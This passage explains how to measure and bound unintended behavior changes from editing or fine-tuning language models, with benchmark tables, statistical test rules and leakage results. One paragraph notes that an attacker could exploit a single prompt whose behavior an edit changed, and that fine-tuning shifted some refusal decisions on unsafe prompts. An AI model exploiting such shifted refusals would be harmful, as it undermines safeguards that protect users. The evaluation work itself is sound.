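The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after 3,000 CounterFact edits. The model wrote out its answers, with or without a question-answering context in the prompt. "One-layer training" is fine-tuning of one carefully chosen layer.

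| Method | Edits, with context | Edits, without context | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No editing | 1.2 | 0.3 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| One-layer training | 61.1 | 10.9 | 69.4 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 76.5 |

CrispEdit preserved general abilities far better than AlphaEdit, although AlphaEdit's edits worked more often without the context. One-layer training preserved these abilities almost as well as CrispEdit but stored fewer of the new facts. CrispEdit still reduced accuracy on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge from 58.0% to 54.0%. Yang and colleagues argue that strict projection makes new facts harder to write, and they extend this argument to CrispEdit, but they did not include CrispEdit in their comparison.

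Neither method limits the change for a particular prompt. A developer can get a limit by running both models on the prompt and measuring the divergence. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proves that an edit cannot change which option a model prefers unless the divergence is at least g²/2, where g is the original gap in probability between the model's top two options. In the yes–no example at z = 6, this threshold is 0.495. The measured divergence of 0.68 is above it, so the answer may change. Using the Fisher estimate of 0.044 instead would wrongly rule out a change.

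### What a sample of prompts can prove

For prompts that the developer has not run, the evidence has to be statistical. If none of n independent prompts changes, the 95% upper limit on the share of prompts that change is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 5%. This rule gives the earlier limit of 1.2% for 250 unchanged prompts and a limit of 0.1% for 3,000. A single change among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

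The calculation assumes the test prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as the prompts users will send. If some prompts become up to ten times as common after the test, the limit rises to 1%. An attacker can do much more damage by finding one prompt on which the edit changed the model's behavior and sending only that prompt. This matters when the protected behavior is a refusal. After Usama and Qadir trained models on medical questions, 1.4% to 2.1% of the models' decisions to refuse or answer unsafe prompts changed, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% when they reran the original model.

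The developer must also choose the edit before looking at the test results. Suppose they test 20 edits, each of which changes the model's behavior on 0.1% of prompts. Each edit has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 prompts with no change detected, so if the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one edit passes. Dividing the allowed error probability by 20 corrects for this but raises the number of prompts needed to about 6,000. If the developer uses the results to design the next edit, the old prompts no longer provide a fair test, and the simplest remedy is to draw a new sample.

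Repeatedly testing a growing sample causes a similar error. In simulations by Usama and Qadir, a standard 95% test recomputed every five prompts wrongly approved 33% of edits with a true change rate of 2%. They use a test that stays valid whenever the developer stops. It works like a bet that the change rate is below a limit ε. In its simplest form, the stake starts at 1, grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε) for each unchanged prompt and drops to zero at the first change. If the true rate is ε or higher, the stake does not grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. For ε = 2%, reaching 20 takes 149 unchanged prompts. The practical version needs 172 because it divides the stake among several bets so that some changes can occur without reducing the total to zero.

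Before training, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a rule that defines where behavior may change. Every changed decision outside that region counts as leakage. Usama and Qadir tested this method on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on medical questions, 9.9% of its answers outside medicine changed. Its accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the leakage.

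None of their ordinary updates with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, met even a 5% limit. Adding a training penalty for diverging from the original model's answers on a separate set of prompts reduced leakage to 1.4% for the medical update. That version passed the 5% test after 650 prompts. In their implementations, MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed 2.4% to 3.6% of unrelated answers on Qwen, and both passed the 5% test. On Llama-3.1-8B, they changed 7.7% to 18.2%.

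The overall rate, like a benchmark average, can be misleading. One fact-editing update changed only 5.3% of Qwen's answers outside the declared region but about 90% of those about facts close to the edited ones. A developer who cares about a particular group of inputs needs to test it separately.

Run-to-run differences like those that Nguyen and colleagues observed also limit how strict such tests can be. Running the unedited Qwen with a different batch size changed 0.7% of its multiple-choice answers, or about 21 in a sample of 3,000 prompts. An edit therefore cannot meet a 0.1% limit unless the developer makes the computation repeatable. For open-ended chat, changing the batch size altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's, as judged by another model. No edit passed the open-ended chat test, even with a limit of 10%.
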